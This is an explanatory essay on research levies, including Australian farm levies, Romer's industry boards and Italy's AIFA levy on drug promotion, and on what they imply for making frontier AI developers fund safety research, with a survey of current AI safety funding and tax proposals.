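# Making industries pay for public research, and what the precedents imply for AI safety

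## What is a research levy, and why would anyone impose one?

A research levy is a payment that a law or regulator requires from firms in an industry and reserves, at least partly, for research. Australia introduced one for wine grapes in 1929. Individual growers had been reluctant to pay for research and marketing that other growers could use for free, according to *Towards Levyathan?* (2023), a review of such charges by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic research body. Other governments have since made drug companies, nuclear operators and gambling firms pay for research, and some people now want the companies that build advanced AI to pay too.

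Those companies are the frontier developers, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training uses an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text, images and other data to adjust the model until it can write, program or answer questions. The number of operations is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The developer then sells access, often billing by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. AI safety research aims to make such systems behave as intended, measure their dangers and limit the damage if they fail. It includes testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen and whether a model hides what it is doing.

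### Taxes, fees, mandates and pledges

Statisticians would usually class a research levy as a tax. The Office for National Statistics (2019), which classifies the British government's income, counts a payment as a tax if it is compulsory and "unrequited", meaning that the payer gets nothing commensurate back. A payment is a fee if the agency does identifiable work for the payer and charges in proportion to the cost of that work, as with a driving test. British visa charges count as taxes because the Home Office deliberately sets them above cost and spends the surplus on other things, such as keeping class A drugs out of the country. Under the same guidance, a charge on a business can be a tax if the money benefits the industry in general, which describes most research levies fairly well.

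The Productivity Commission takes a slightly more favourable view of the old farm levies. Growers do benefit, but collectively, which is partly why they ask for the levies and keep voting for them. Much of the argument over levies is about whether a benefit to a whole industry counts as a benefit to each of its members.

The practical differences are easier to state. A general tax falls on a wide range of people or firms and goes into a common pot, from which the legislature decides what to buy. A research levy falls on one industry, and somebody has settled in advance what the money is for. A regulator's fee also falls on one industry, but it pays for inspecting or licensing the firm that hands it over. (Real fees are messier than the definition. When the UK's National Audit Office examined a group of charged public services in 2025, none of them recovered its costs consistently.)

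Under a spending mandate, the law requires a firm to spend a set share of its money on its own research. The firm keeps control of the money, hires the researchers and chooses the projects. Under a voluntary pledge, the firm promises to fund research without being required to, and can stop when money is short or a rival declines to match it.

Anyone who designs a levy has to choose who pays, on what base, who holds the money and who picks the research. The base is the quantity on which the state charges the levy, such as revenue, output or capacity; for AI it might be revenue, research spending or computing. The economist Romer (1993) made all four choices for an imaginary widget industry in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*. Once enough of the industry had voted for the scheme, every firm selling widgets in the country would pay,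 including foreign firms. The base would be domestic sales, so at a rate of 1 percent, a firm with $100 million in annual domestic sales would owe $1 million a year. The money would go to private non-profit boards without passing through the government, and the boards would hold it and pick the projects. Each firm could choose which board to pay, or start a new one if it disliked them all.

Changing even one of these choices creates a different institution. Firms would lose control of the research questions if the same 1 percent went to a public research council, and makers of cheap widgets would pay a larger share of the total if the levy were a flat sum per widget.

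### Free riding and external harm

One reason to compel firms to pay for research is that their competitors can use some findings without helping to fund them. Romer distinguishes rival goods from nonrival ones. If you eat a fish, I can't, but any number of people can use a chemical formula without using it up. Economists call a nonrival good a public good if nobody can keep it from people who didn't pay for it.

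Suppose a research project costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five firms. No firm will fund it alone, since it would spend 10 to gain 4, but together the firms would gain 20. A levy of 2 on each firm covers the cost and leaves each 2 better off, so the firms might well vote for it.

Firms need a levy even though they all gain from the research, because each gains more by letting the others pay for it. If one of the five firms stays out, the other four pay 2.5 each and come out 1.5 ahead, while the fifth gets the full benefit of 4 for nothing. If a second firm leaves, the remaining three pay 3.33 each and come out only 0.67 ahead. If a third leaves, the last two would have to pay 5 each for something worth 4, so the project doesn't get funded. Benefiting from research without helping to pay for it is called free riding.

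By the same arithmetic, five firms might fund the research without a law if they could agree on which three would contribute. The Productivity Commission notes that two or three firms can reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it, but that several hundred farms probably can't. Romer gives the example of CableLabs, a research organisation in Colorado that collected a voluntary 2 cents per subscriber per month from cable television companies serving 85 percent of American subscribers. He took its existence as a sign of a much larger unmet demand for shared research, but it could equally be a sign that some industries don't need to be compelled. Since only a handful of companies train frontier models, free riding alone is a weaker argument for a levy on them than it was for one on grape growers.

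Now suppose the project still costs 10 but is worth 1 to each of the five firms and 30 to the public, because it would prevent accidents that harm people outside the industry. Together the firms would spend 10 to gain 5, so they would refuse even if each were certain that the others would pay. Yet the project is worth 35 once the public's benefit is included. A levy of 2 per firm would fund it but leave each firm 1 worse off, so the industry would never vote for the levy and only the state could impose it. The problem here is external harm, which is damage that an activity does to people outside the firms that profit from it.

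When the problem is free riding, an industry vote is a decent check on whether the research is worth its price, which is why the Productivity Commission recommends regular ballots. But firms will vote against any levy meant to address external harm, good or bad, so a vote can't be used to tell which kind it is. Someone else has to estimate the 30, and the estimate may be poor.

It is also unclear why the industry should pay rather than taxpayers. If the public gains 30, taxpayers could pay the 10 themselves and still come out 20 ahead. The usual argument for charging the industry is that its activity creates the danger, and that people buy too much of a product when its price leaves out the damage. The Productivity Commission accepts this reasoning on two conditions: the industry has to be the source of the harm, and each firm's payment should rise and fall with the harm it causes. A levy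 on sales fails the second condition, because a careful firm and a reckless one with the same sales pay the same amount. Such a levy can fund research into the harm, but it gives firms no reason to cause less of it.

Collection costs also count against narrow levies, but only slightly. The average Australian farm levy costs about 92 cents per A$100 to collect, compared with 57 cents for the national tax office. Collection is cheaper when a levy has only a few large payers. A levy on five big banks costs the tax office about one cent per A$100.

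AI safety research seems to fall under both headings. Any developer can use a better method for getting models to follow instructions, so each would gladly let a rival pay to develop it. A study of how models might help someone start an epidemic has some value to developers but much more to everyone else.

### The argument over earmarking

Charging an industry and reserving the money for research are separate decisions. A government could tax widgets, put the proceeds into its general budget and fund widget research from there. Earmarking means reserving the proceeds of a tax or fee for a named purpose, and economists have mostly distrusted it.

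The case for a research levy starts with getting legislators to agree to it. They may refuse a new tax because they don't know what it will buy, and refuse new spending because they don't know who will pay. McCleary's review of World Bank experience, *The Earmarking of Government Revenue* (1991), credits Buchanan's *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963), among other works, with showing that earmarking can break this deadlock by offering the tax and the spending as a package. A levy also makes the industry with the problem pay for work on it. It should also shield the budget from yearly haggling, which could matter a good deal for research that takes a decade.

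One objection to this is that earmarking ties spending to what the tax raises instead of to need. In McCleary's example, the yield of a liquor tax reserved for schools is no guide to how much education a country should have. A levy on AI revenue would have the same defect. If revenue tripled, the research budget would triple too, even if there weren't three times as many projects worth funding. The budget would also collapse if revenue did, even if dangerous models stayed in use.

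Britain's Economic Crime Levy charges firms covered by money-laundering rules to help fund the fight against laundering. In 2024–25 it raised less than the £100 million the UK government had expected. The government cut allocations, and departments hired fewer people and hired them later, even though no one had suggested that there was less laundering to investigate. The UK government's *Economic Crime Levy* paper sets out higher charges for regulated firms with UK revenue above £10.2 million, starting with the financial year that began in April 2026.

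Reserving a levy's revenue for one purpose also protects it less than it appears to. McCleary reviewed road funds, which reserve fuel taxes for highways, in five countries. When money ran short, Ghana froze its fund for a time and Mali diverted the money to other uses. In Zaire, the government and public enterprises stopped paying their fuel bills, including the fuel taxes. Only Ghana's fund had some success, but the government there was already determined to repair its roads, so ordinary budget money might have achieved much the same. Road funds in poor countries with strained budgets are an imperfect guide to a research fund in a rich one, but finance ministers anywhere can be tempted to divert reserved money.

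Colombian cities got better results by working in the opposite order. Officials first chose a local improvement, such as a street, then estimated its cost and divided the bill among the landowners who would benefit. This keeps the revenue close to the amount needed. The drawback is that someone has to make a new decision for each project, which earmarking was largely meant to avoid.

### Additionality and capture

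Additionality is the extent to which a levy produces research that nobody would have done without it, and it is the first thing to check when someone claims that a scheme has succeeded. Suppose a levy on the five firms raises 10, all of which goes to research. If the firms cut their own research by 4 because the fund now does that work, and the government trims its grants by 3, total research rises by only 3.

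The effect of a levy is also hard to measure. The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that each dollar of Australian agricultural research adds A$7.82 to the sector's output, net of inputs, over ten years. But that estimate covers research in general, and most of the money for Australian farm research comes from sources other than levies. Isolating the levy's effect would mean comparing industries that pay it with similar ones that don't, but levies cover more than 90 percent of the country's farm production, so few industries are left for comparison. *Rural Research and Development Corporations*, an earlier inquiry into the bodies that spend the farm levies and the government money added to them, concluded that public support was too high because producers had sound financial reasons to fund much of the research themselves. A similar worry applies to AI. Developers already have commercial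 reasons to make their models follow instructions, so a levy that paid for this work might mostly relieve them of a cost.

The other test is capture, where the firms that pay control which questions researchers study or which results they publish. This can happen without anyone intending it. The Productivity Commission warns that if votes depend on how much each firm pays, the largest firms can steer the research towards their own problems while the small ones go on paying. Romer worried more about incumbents using the arrangement against newcomers, so he wanted any firm to be free to set up a rival board.

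How much capture matters depends on why the levy exists. When grape growers pay for research on grapes, their influence over it is mostly useful, because they know which diseases are ruining their crops. But an industry that pays for research into the harm it does to other people can use its influence to avoid the studies whose findings it would least welcome. Letting politicians choose the research is also risky. By Romer's account, the research money that the US Congress steered to favoured projects without peer review grew from $9 million a year in 1982 to $707 million in 1992, and much of it was patronage.

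## Who pays for AI safety research now, and who wants companies made to pay?

Developers, donors and governments fund AI safety research voluntarily, and they spend far more on it than they did a few years ago. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. In August 2026, a single donor committed seven times the upper end of that range.

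### Where the money comes from

Developers' spending on their own safety teams is the hardest part to estimate. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, gives a rough figure of $400 million to $700 million for 2025, which depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. The estimate includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes models less likely to give dangerous answers. It is also a large part of why people would pay to use them, so a developer with no interest in safety would still spend money on it.

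Philanthropy is better documented. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, keeps a running list of the main funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its figures as of 1 November add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses from public statements, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Much of the money also goes to training courses, policy work and events instead of research.

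More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, and that it will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million because it counts two of Coefficient's funds in full. Commitments can be spent over more than one year. For example, Redwood Research, a safety research group, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years.

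Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder on the list, recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, supplied the rest. Manifund lists thirteen funders, but their total funding would probably fall by more than half if these two men stopped giving.

The second-largest entry for 2026, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is one of the least certain. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers AI's effects on young people and defences against pathogens and cyberattacks, as well as model safety. It had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

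Donors can also change their minds. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new groups, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026. Supporters of a levy would expect it to provide steadier funding, though governments can change their minds too, as they did with the road funds in Ghana and Mali.

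Governments seem to spend much less. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project, in grants of up to £1 million. Some of this money was private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), and Microsoft, Anthropic and several foundations also contributed. The Alignment Project already looks a little like a fund that a research levy might pay for, since companies help finance it and a public body runs it. But each company chose whether to give and how much.

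In the United States, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the 2026 financial year. Up to $10 million of this was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, roughly the American counterpart of the British institute. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes by two Carnegie Mellon researchers, gives these figures. NIST has asked for $73 million for 2027.

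*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post, claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Even if that was true then, it is probably not true now. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that governments spent $100 million to $200 million in 2025, when Coefficient alone committed $351 million. The same page puts all philanthropy that year at no more than $250 million, which is a reason to be wary of its other figures too. The forum post also counts about $268 million that venture capitalists have put into safety startups. Those investors expect a profit, so their money is unlikely to go to research that nobody can sell.

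AI developers have agreed to pool money for safety research without a law requiring it, but so little that one wealthy donor could have covered it. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, set up an AI Safety Fund of "$10 million+". The fund gave out most of the money in 2024 and 2025 and announced its most recent grantees in December 2025. Manifund thinks the fund is now winding down.

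Some companies have made separate pledges since. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Nvidia values the five-year pledge at $250 million. That is a lot of computing for academics who have trouble getting any, but it may cost Nvidia less than $250 million because computing is close to its own product.

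If spending by developers and governments has grown since 2025 at the rates that *Safety Spending at Scale* assumes, their combined spending in 2026 is between $0.7 billion and $1.45 billion. Adding philanthropy brings the total to roughly $2.6 billion to $3.3 billion. These totals combine guesses of very different quality.

By comparison, Anthropic alone has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. This averages about $52 billion a year, or sixteen to twenty times the estimate for all spending on AI safety. The comparison is crude because Anthropic will use much of that computing to serve customers and some of it for safety experiments. The ratio also doesn't show how much money the field could spend well. A levy of one percent of Anthropic's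 average yearly commitment could raise about $520 million a year, close to what philanthropists gave to the whole field in 2025.

### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary joint commitment at the White House that has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the commitment covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

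None of these is a duty to fund research. A company that hires an auditor pays for its own inspection, which is closer to a regulator's fee than to a research levy, and the findings may not help anyone else make a model safer. Nvidia made its pledge of computing two weeks after signing, but that was a separate decision, and the computing is for Britain. The *Common Dreams* piece dismisses the whole accord as self-regulation and calls for Congress to pass laws on licensing, independent safety evaluation and liability before Anthropic sells shares to the public.

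### Proposals to charge AI companies

Several American politicians want to make AI companies pay, though mostly for things other than safety research. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked for the most. His June 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would tax the companies in shares instead of money. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, whether from data centres, chips, advanced robots or models that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of it. A firm with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and if it later issued 10 million to its staff, it would owe the Treasury 10 million more.

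Sanders expects the resulting fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5 percent a year, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. That would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. It isn't obvious where the cash would come from, because the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. The fund would therefore depend heavily on dividends, which unprofitable companies rarely pay. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all unprofitable.

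The bill reserves the payouts for direct payments to the public and for things like health care, education and housing, but it could still affect safety research. A commission of seven would vote the government's shares and put representatives on company boards, where they could favour public safety even at the expense of profit. They might use that power to make a developer spend more on safety research. This would amount to a spending mandate imposed by a shareholder, and it would depend entirely on whom the president and the Senate chose for the commission. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) also argues for a tax that would make the public a co-owner of AI.

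In the summer of 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill that would charge major AI companies in cash. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would owe the larger of two amounts, a percentage of the value of its tokens or a percentage of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated firms. The rates start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue. At these rates, a company with $10 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth $12 billion would owe $300 million, because the charge on its revenue exceeds the $240 million charge on its tokens. The token charge would apply only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if the company gave many of them away.

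These rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Tying revenue to unemployment makes sense for funding jobs, but it would suit safety research badly, because a model could become much more dangerous without unemployment rising.

Other proposals are less specific. Senator Mark Kelly has suggested, in a policy roadmap, an AI Horizon Fund to which technology firms would contribute money for workers, infrastructure and repairing environmental damage. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly according to their data centres' energy use and spend the proceeds on workers. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and changes to the tax treatment of data centres, with some of the revenue helping people who lose their jobs to AI. According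 to Faivre and Cen, Virginia's legislature has gone further than any of them and approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Some of the companies that would have to pay are in favour, at least in general terms. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told readers that his firm would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on AI tokens. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the tax and public-ownership proposals before Congress.

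The best-known proposal in Europe comes from Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral. He wants a levy on the revenue of every firm that sells or operates AI models commercially in Europe, including American and Chinese firms. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* gives no rate. The money would go to a central fund for new creative work and Europe's cultural sectors, and in return the companies would be protected from lawsuits over training their models on material that anyone can find online. Mensch presumably expects this protection to be worth more to Mistral than the levy would cost. Developers would have no such obvious reason to support a levy for safety research unless a government offered them something in exchange.

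Ramzanali's paper, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in October 2026, lists such ideas without recommending any one of them. Data centre operators and cloud providers would pay the first ten, which include charges on electricity, water and property. Two more fall on chips and three on data. Another ten fall on AI companies and their products, including taxes on revenue, tokens and windfall profits. Employers would pay four taxes on automation, such as a charge for laying people off, and the last five are changes to general taxes, such as a wealth tax. Besides raising money, Ramzanali wants taxes to serve other purposes, such as making data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and checking the power of large companies.

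### Would any of this pay for safety research?

None of these proposals, as their sponsors and reporters describe them, reserves money for AI safety research. The main reason is probably concern about jobs. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll for the campaign group Working Families Power in which 69 percent of working-class voters favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, to pay for worker support. An October 2026 poll of presidential battleground states found 64 percent support for new taxes on AI and big technology companies in general. Advocacy groups published both polls, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but politicians can tell from them that taxing AI to help workers is popular. Neither poll shows that voters want to tax AI to pay for alignment researchers.

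In forum posts, some people who worry about AI risk have discussed taxing large training runs. They list safety research as one possible use of the money, usually alongside retraining or a basic income, but don't work out who would spend it. Others have proposed that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety, which would be a spending mandate.

Faivre and Cen come closest to arguing for a research levy. They give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to compensate the people it harms, and to fund the government's capacity to oversee the industry. That capacity includes auditing, tools for evaluating models, systems for reporting incidents and public research infrastructure. They argue that existing and proposed AI laws rely on somebody being able to do this work but don't fund it. Companies can finance their own compliance, but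 free riding would leave the shared tools of regulation underfunded.

Much of this overlaps with AI safety research. A better test of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen is both useful to a regulator and a research result. Work on training models to do what their developers intend fits less easily, and an oversight agency might reasonably decide that it was the developer's job.

Funding oversight also avoids an awkward calculation. To discourage harm efficiently, a government would have to set the tax at about the cost of the additional harm that each unit of the taxed activity causes. For catastrophic risk nobody knows that number, and Faivre and Cen call the estimates inherently speculative. A tax that only has to pay for oversight can start from the oversight budget. If Congress wanted to raise $500 million a year, it could work backwards to a rate without first agreeing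 on the odds of disaster. (It would still have to decide that $500 million was the right amount, and those odds would come up again there.)

They also see a political advantage. Most American legislation needs 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. There is also precedent for charging an industry for its own oversight, since tobacco companies pay fees that support their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. But Faivre and Cen point out that the revenue is only sure to go to oversight if the law earmarks it.

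### The case against charging them

Opponents argue that a tax would make AI more expensive to develop and use, and so slow down a technology that could raise productivity and living standards. Faivre and Cen accept the danger and answer that a tax meant to fund oversight can be set just high enough to do so. At that scale the objection is fairly weak. The $73 million that the American standards institute has requested for 2027 is about 0.14 percent of Anthropic's average annual commitment to computing, and it is hard to believe that a charge of this size would slow anyone down. A 50 percent tax on shares is another matter, because it would halve what founders and investors own and might well discourage them from starting the next company. (Some people would welcome a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that developers must improve their models less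 quickly.)

Competition with China is a harder problem, or at least a more common objection. Faivre and Cen describe two ways a tax could help foreign rivals. Companies that stay might have less to spend on research, and those that can move might train their models or book their profits elsewhere. They suggest that governments act together, which would be ideal but is unlikely to happen soon. They also suggest taxing the purchase of AI services, since customers move less easily than data centres. A charge on US sales would apply at the same rate to a Chinese developer and to OpenAI, just as Mensch's levy would treat all companies selling in Europe alike.

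This doesn't remove the disadvantage completely. An American developer makes a large share of its sales in America, while a Chinese developer may sell mostly in China and pay nothing there, so the American one would have less money for research. If the rate were a fraction of a percent, this difference would probably be negligible compared with the many others between American and Chinese developers, such as their access to chips.

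Companies might also shape the tax to suit themselves. They have money, expertise and an interest in the details, while the people the tax is meant to protect are scattered and mostly not following the issue. Faivre and Cen warn that lobbying could produce exemptions for the largest firms and push the cost onto smaller ones. They propose careful design and regular adjustment, but that wouldn't help much, because companies would lobby over the adjustments too. A simple charge with few exemptions would at least give them less to lobby for.

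The last objection is that paying would make the companies look respectable. A firm that has paid for safety research may feel entitled to carry on as before, and the public may agree. Faivre and Cen call this a moral license and think it especially worrying when the harm is irreversible, as it could be with unsafe AI development. The *Common Dreams* piece raises a related objection to compensation and insurance, which assume that someone can pay for the damage afterwards, because nobody can do that after a catastrophe. It argues instead for licensing and for the power to stop a dangerous project before it starts.

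Faivre and Cen reply that a tax should accompany such rules, not replace them, and that it raises revenue whether or not companies behave better. Another argument for a research levy is that it pays for work before the damage happens. It is unclear whether a levy would make licensing more or less likely. It could fund the tests regulators need to enforce a licence, or it could give legislators an excuse to feel that they had dealt with the problem. But voluntary funding also risks making companies look good, probably more than a levy would. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money and was named in the headline of a government announcement, publicity that companies don't usually get for paying a tax.

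## What happened when drug companies had to fund independent trials?

Italy has made drug companies pay towards independent research since 2004, whereas none of the proposals for AI companies reserves money for safety research. The drug companies have no say in which studies get the money. Some of it has paid for trials that no firm had much reason to run, and at least one of those trials changed what the national health service provides. The companies owe the levy every year, but calls for proposals come very irregularly, so trials have had to wait.

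### A levy on promotion

By 30 April each year, every drug company operating in Italy must declare how much it spent on promotion in the previous year and pay 5 percent of that spending, excluding promotional staff costs, into a fund at the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA). These rules come from the Ministero della Salute's *Legge 326 del 2003* (2003), the text of the law that also created the agency. A company that spent €10 million on promotion, including €6 million on sales representatives, would owe 5 percent of the remaining €4 million, or €200,000.

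The law doesn't state why the levy is based on promotion, but the reason is fairly easy to guess from the rest of the same article. The article caps the health service's spending on drugs, and it lets AIFA reimburse a new drug with no therapeutic advantage only if it costs no more than the cheapest drug of its type. To apply that rule, AIFA needs trials that compare new drugs with old ones. Companies have little reason to run these trials, since their own product might do worse, but they spend heavily on promoting it to doctors. The levy puts a little of that money into testing whether the promotion is justified. It might discourage some promotion, but that would do less harm than discouraging research, which a charge on research budgets would have done.

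The drawback is that companies calculate their own promotional spending, which determines how much they owe. They can lower their bill by calling promotion something else, or by having their own staff do more of it. In a 2017 letter to all drug companies, *Autocertificazione e relativo contributo ex art. 48, commi 17 e 18*, AIFA reminded them that a false declaration is a crime and reserved the right to have other authorities check the declarations. Even companies that spent nothing on promotion had to file one.

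The rate went up in 2022. Under the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 10 novembre 2021, n. 175* (2021), a law on rare diseases, companies pay another 2 percent of what they spend on promotion to health professionals. The new article doesn't repeat the exclusion for staff costs, so the original 5 percent and the new 2 percent may apply to different amounts. The extra money is for work on rare diseases, including trials, monitoring of new treatments and tests for newborn babies.

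Taxpayers seem to bear part of the cost. The 2021 law sets aside €3.29 million a year from 2024 to cover lost tax revenue, presumably because companies deduct the payment from their taxable profits. At Italy's 24 percent corporate tax rate, this would mean the government expected the extra 2 percent to raise about €14 million a year.

The law reserves half of the original 5 percent for buying drugs for patients, either orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, or promising drugs for serious illnesses that aren't yet on the market. The other half is split between research, an independent centre for drug information, a programme that monitors side effects, and training for health workers. The law sets no minimum for research, so AIFA can legally stop funding trials altogether.

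### How AIFA chooses the trials

AIFA chooses the themes, and researchers propose the questions. AIFA (2025) offered €20 million for a call on antibiotic resistance and precision medicine, in grants of up to €1 million. Only public and non-profit institutions could apply. Neither the institution nor any hospital taking part could hold the marketing licence for a drug in the trial or have a financial stake in the company that did. The doctor leading the trial couldn't own the patent or already be running another AIFA-funded study. Drug companies could contribute only towards the cost of the drugs.

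For each call, AIFA appoints a committee of experts, which scores every proposal from 1 to 9 on five criteria: originality, scientific quality, feasibility, value to the health service and the researchers' record. Proposals need 25 points out of 45 to qualify. The committee also checks whether the budget is reasonable, and AIFA's board approves the final ranking. Any money left over goes to later calls.

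These rules keep out the companies that pay, but AIFA also has a stake in the results. It negotiates drug prices, so it gains when a trial finds that the cheaper of two treatments works as well. Under the rules, it could still avoid funding trials that might show the expensive drug is worth its price. This is probably a smaller danger than letting manufacturers choose the trials, because AIFA doesn't run them and the researchers can publish what they find.

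Far more researchers apply than AIFA can fund. AIFA received 100 proposals for a separate call on rare diseases (AIFA, 2025) and almost a year later selected 19 of them, at a total cost of €17.6 million (AIFA, 2026). The average was about €924,000 per project, close to the maximum for the other call.

In the programme's early years, independent research in Italy had other support besides the levy. A ministerial decree of December 2004, replaced by another in November 2021, gave non-commercial trials of licensed drugs free ethics committee review and made the health service pay for the drugs. *Rationale and design of an independent randomised controlled trial*, which describes a comparison of two drug combinations for schizophrenia, credits this support with letting the researchers work on a low budget.

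### What the first trials found

From 2005 to 2007, AIFA funded 151 studies for about €78 million. Of these, 64 were on rare diseases and cost €13.7 million, or about €214,000 each. The others averaged around €740,000.

Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016), in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, followed up the 64 projects on rare diseases, two of which never had a signed contract. They searched a database of medical journals for articles by the lead investigators and matched them to the projects by title and content. By the end of November 2015 they had found published results from 39 of the remaining 62 projects, or 63 percent.

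The median time from contract to publication was 74 months, a little over six years. The raw publication rate of 63 percent slightly understates the programme's record, because later projects had had less time to publish. Investigators had published 16 of the 20 projects from 2005 but only 8 of the 19 from 2007. To correct for this, Traversa and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the chance of publication over time and counts each project only for as long as it was observed. They estimated that a project had a 77 percent chance of publication within nine years.

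This is a respectable record for medical research. Ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved 894 trials with patients, and researchers published 59 percent of them within a median of nearly twelve years. Italian researchers may have done better partly because their contracts obliged them to publish. The agency also released the money as projects reached agreed milestones, and could reclaim what a failed project hadn't used.

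The more rigorous projects were less likely to have produced an article. Researchers had published 21 of the 39 randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, compared with 18 of the 23 trials with no comparison group. With so few projects, the difference could be luck, but it may also be because randomised trials took longer.

The importance of the results is harder to judge. Traversa and colleagues classified 4 of the 39 articles as potential breakthroughs and 12 as conclusive, of which six supported an existing treatment and six counted against one. The other 23 offered promising ideas that needed more research. But this classification relied on the investigators' own conclusions, and investigators tend to judge their own work favorably.

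The follow-up has two larger limits. It covers only the rare-disease projects, which received less than a fifth of the money, so it doesn't show how well the other 87 studies did. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the research would have happened without AIFA's funding. Traversa and colleagues argue that companies would have been unlikely to run many of these trials, which is plausible, since a company gains little from testing an old drug whose patent has expired. But a charity or the health ministry might have paid for some of them. One of the four breakthroughs was a gene therapy for children born without a working immune system, and the Telethon charity was already funding it when AIFA joined. All ten patients were alive after four years, and a drug company later agreed to develop the treatment.

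### Trials that changed practice or prices

Another of the four breakthroughs came from a trial that compared two targets for treating polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the body makes too many red blood cells. The researchers enrolled 365 patients and tried to keep red cells below 45 percent of blood volume in one group and between 45 and 50 percent in the other. Patients in the group with the higher target had almost four times the rate of major blood clots and deaths from heart disease and stroke. The trial was close to an ideal use of the levy, because doctors everywhere can use the lower target and nobody can patent it.

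The trial most obviously relevant to prices compared two treatments for haemophilia A. People with this disease lack factor VIII, a protein that blood needs to clot. Doctors replace it with either a version taken from donated plasma or a more expensive, genetically engineered one. Some patients develop antibodies that stop the treatment from working. Among 251 patients who had never been treated before, those on the engineered version developed antibodies at nearly twice the rate of those on the plasma version.

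Italy spent about €200 million on factor VIII in 2015, and the engineered version made up 80 percent of use, although the plasma version cost at least 30 percent less. Traversa and colleagues conclude that the health service could save more in one year than all 62 projects had cost. Their arithmetic is right if everyone switches, which would save about €48 million. But the trial enrolled only new patients, so it gives much less reason to switch people who have used the engineered version safely for years. The study also doesn't show that the health service actually saved any money.

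The clearest change of policy came from a smaller trial of low-dose rituximab in patients with blood vessel inflammation caused by hepatitis C. After seeing the results, AIFA decided that the health service could provide this dose to all patients with the condition. This was the only explicit regulatory decision that Traversa and colleagues found, though they allow that there may have been others.

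### Why the calls stopped

AIFA dropped the separate call for rare diseases after 2007, when few of its projects could have finished. It held general calls in 2008, 2010 and 2012, and then suspended the programme. It didn't finalise the 2012 call until March 2016. Traversa and colleagues blame the suspension on some scepticism about the quality of independent research, and suggest that the lack of quick results may have led to a "shortsighted decision". Other reasons may have mattered more, but the timing would fit their explanation. If the typical trial takes six years to publish, a programme will have few published results after three.

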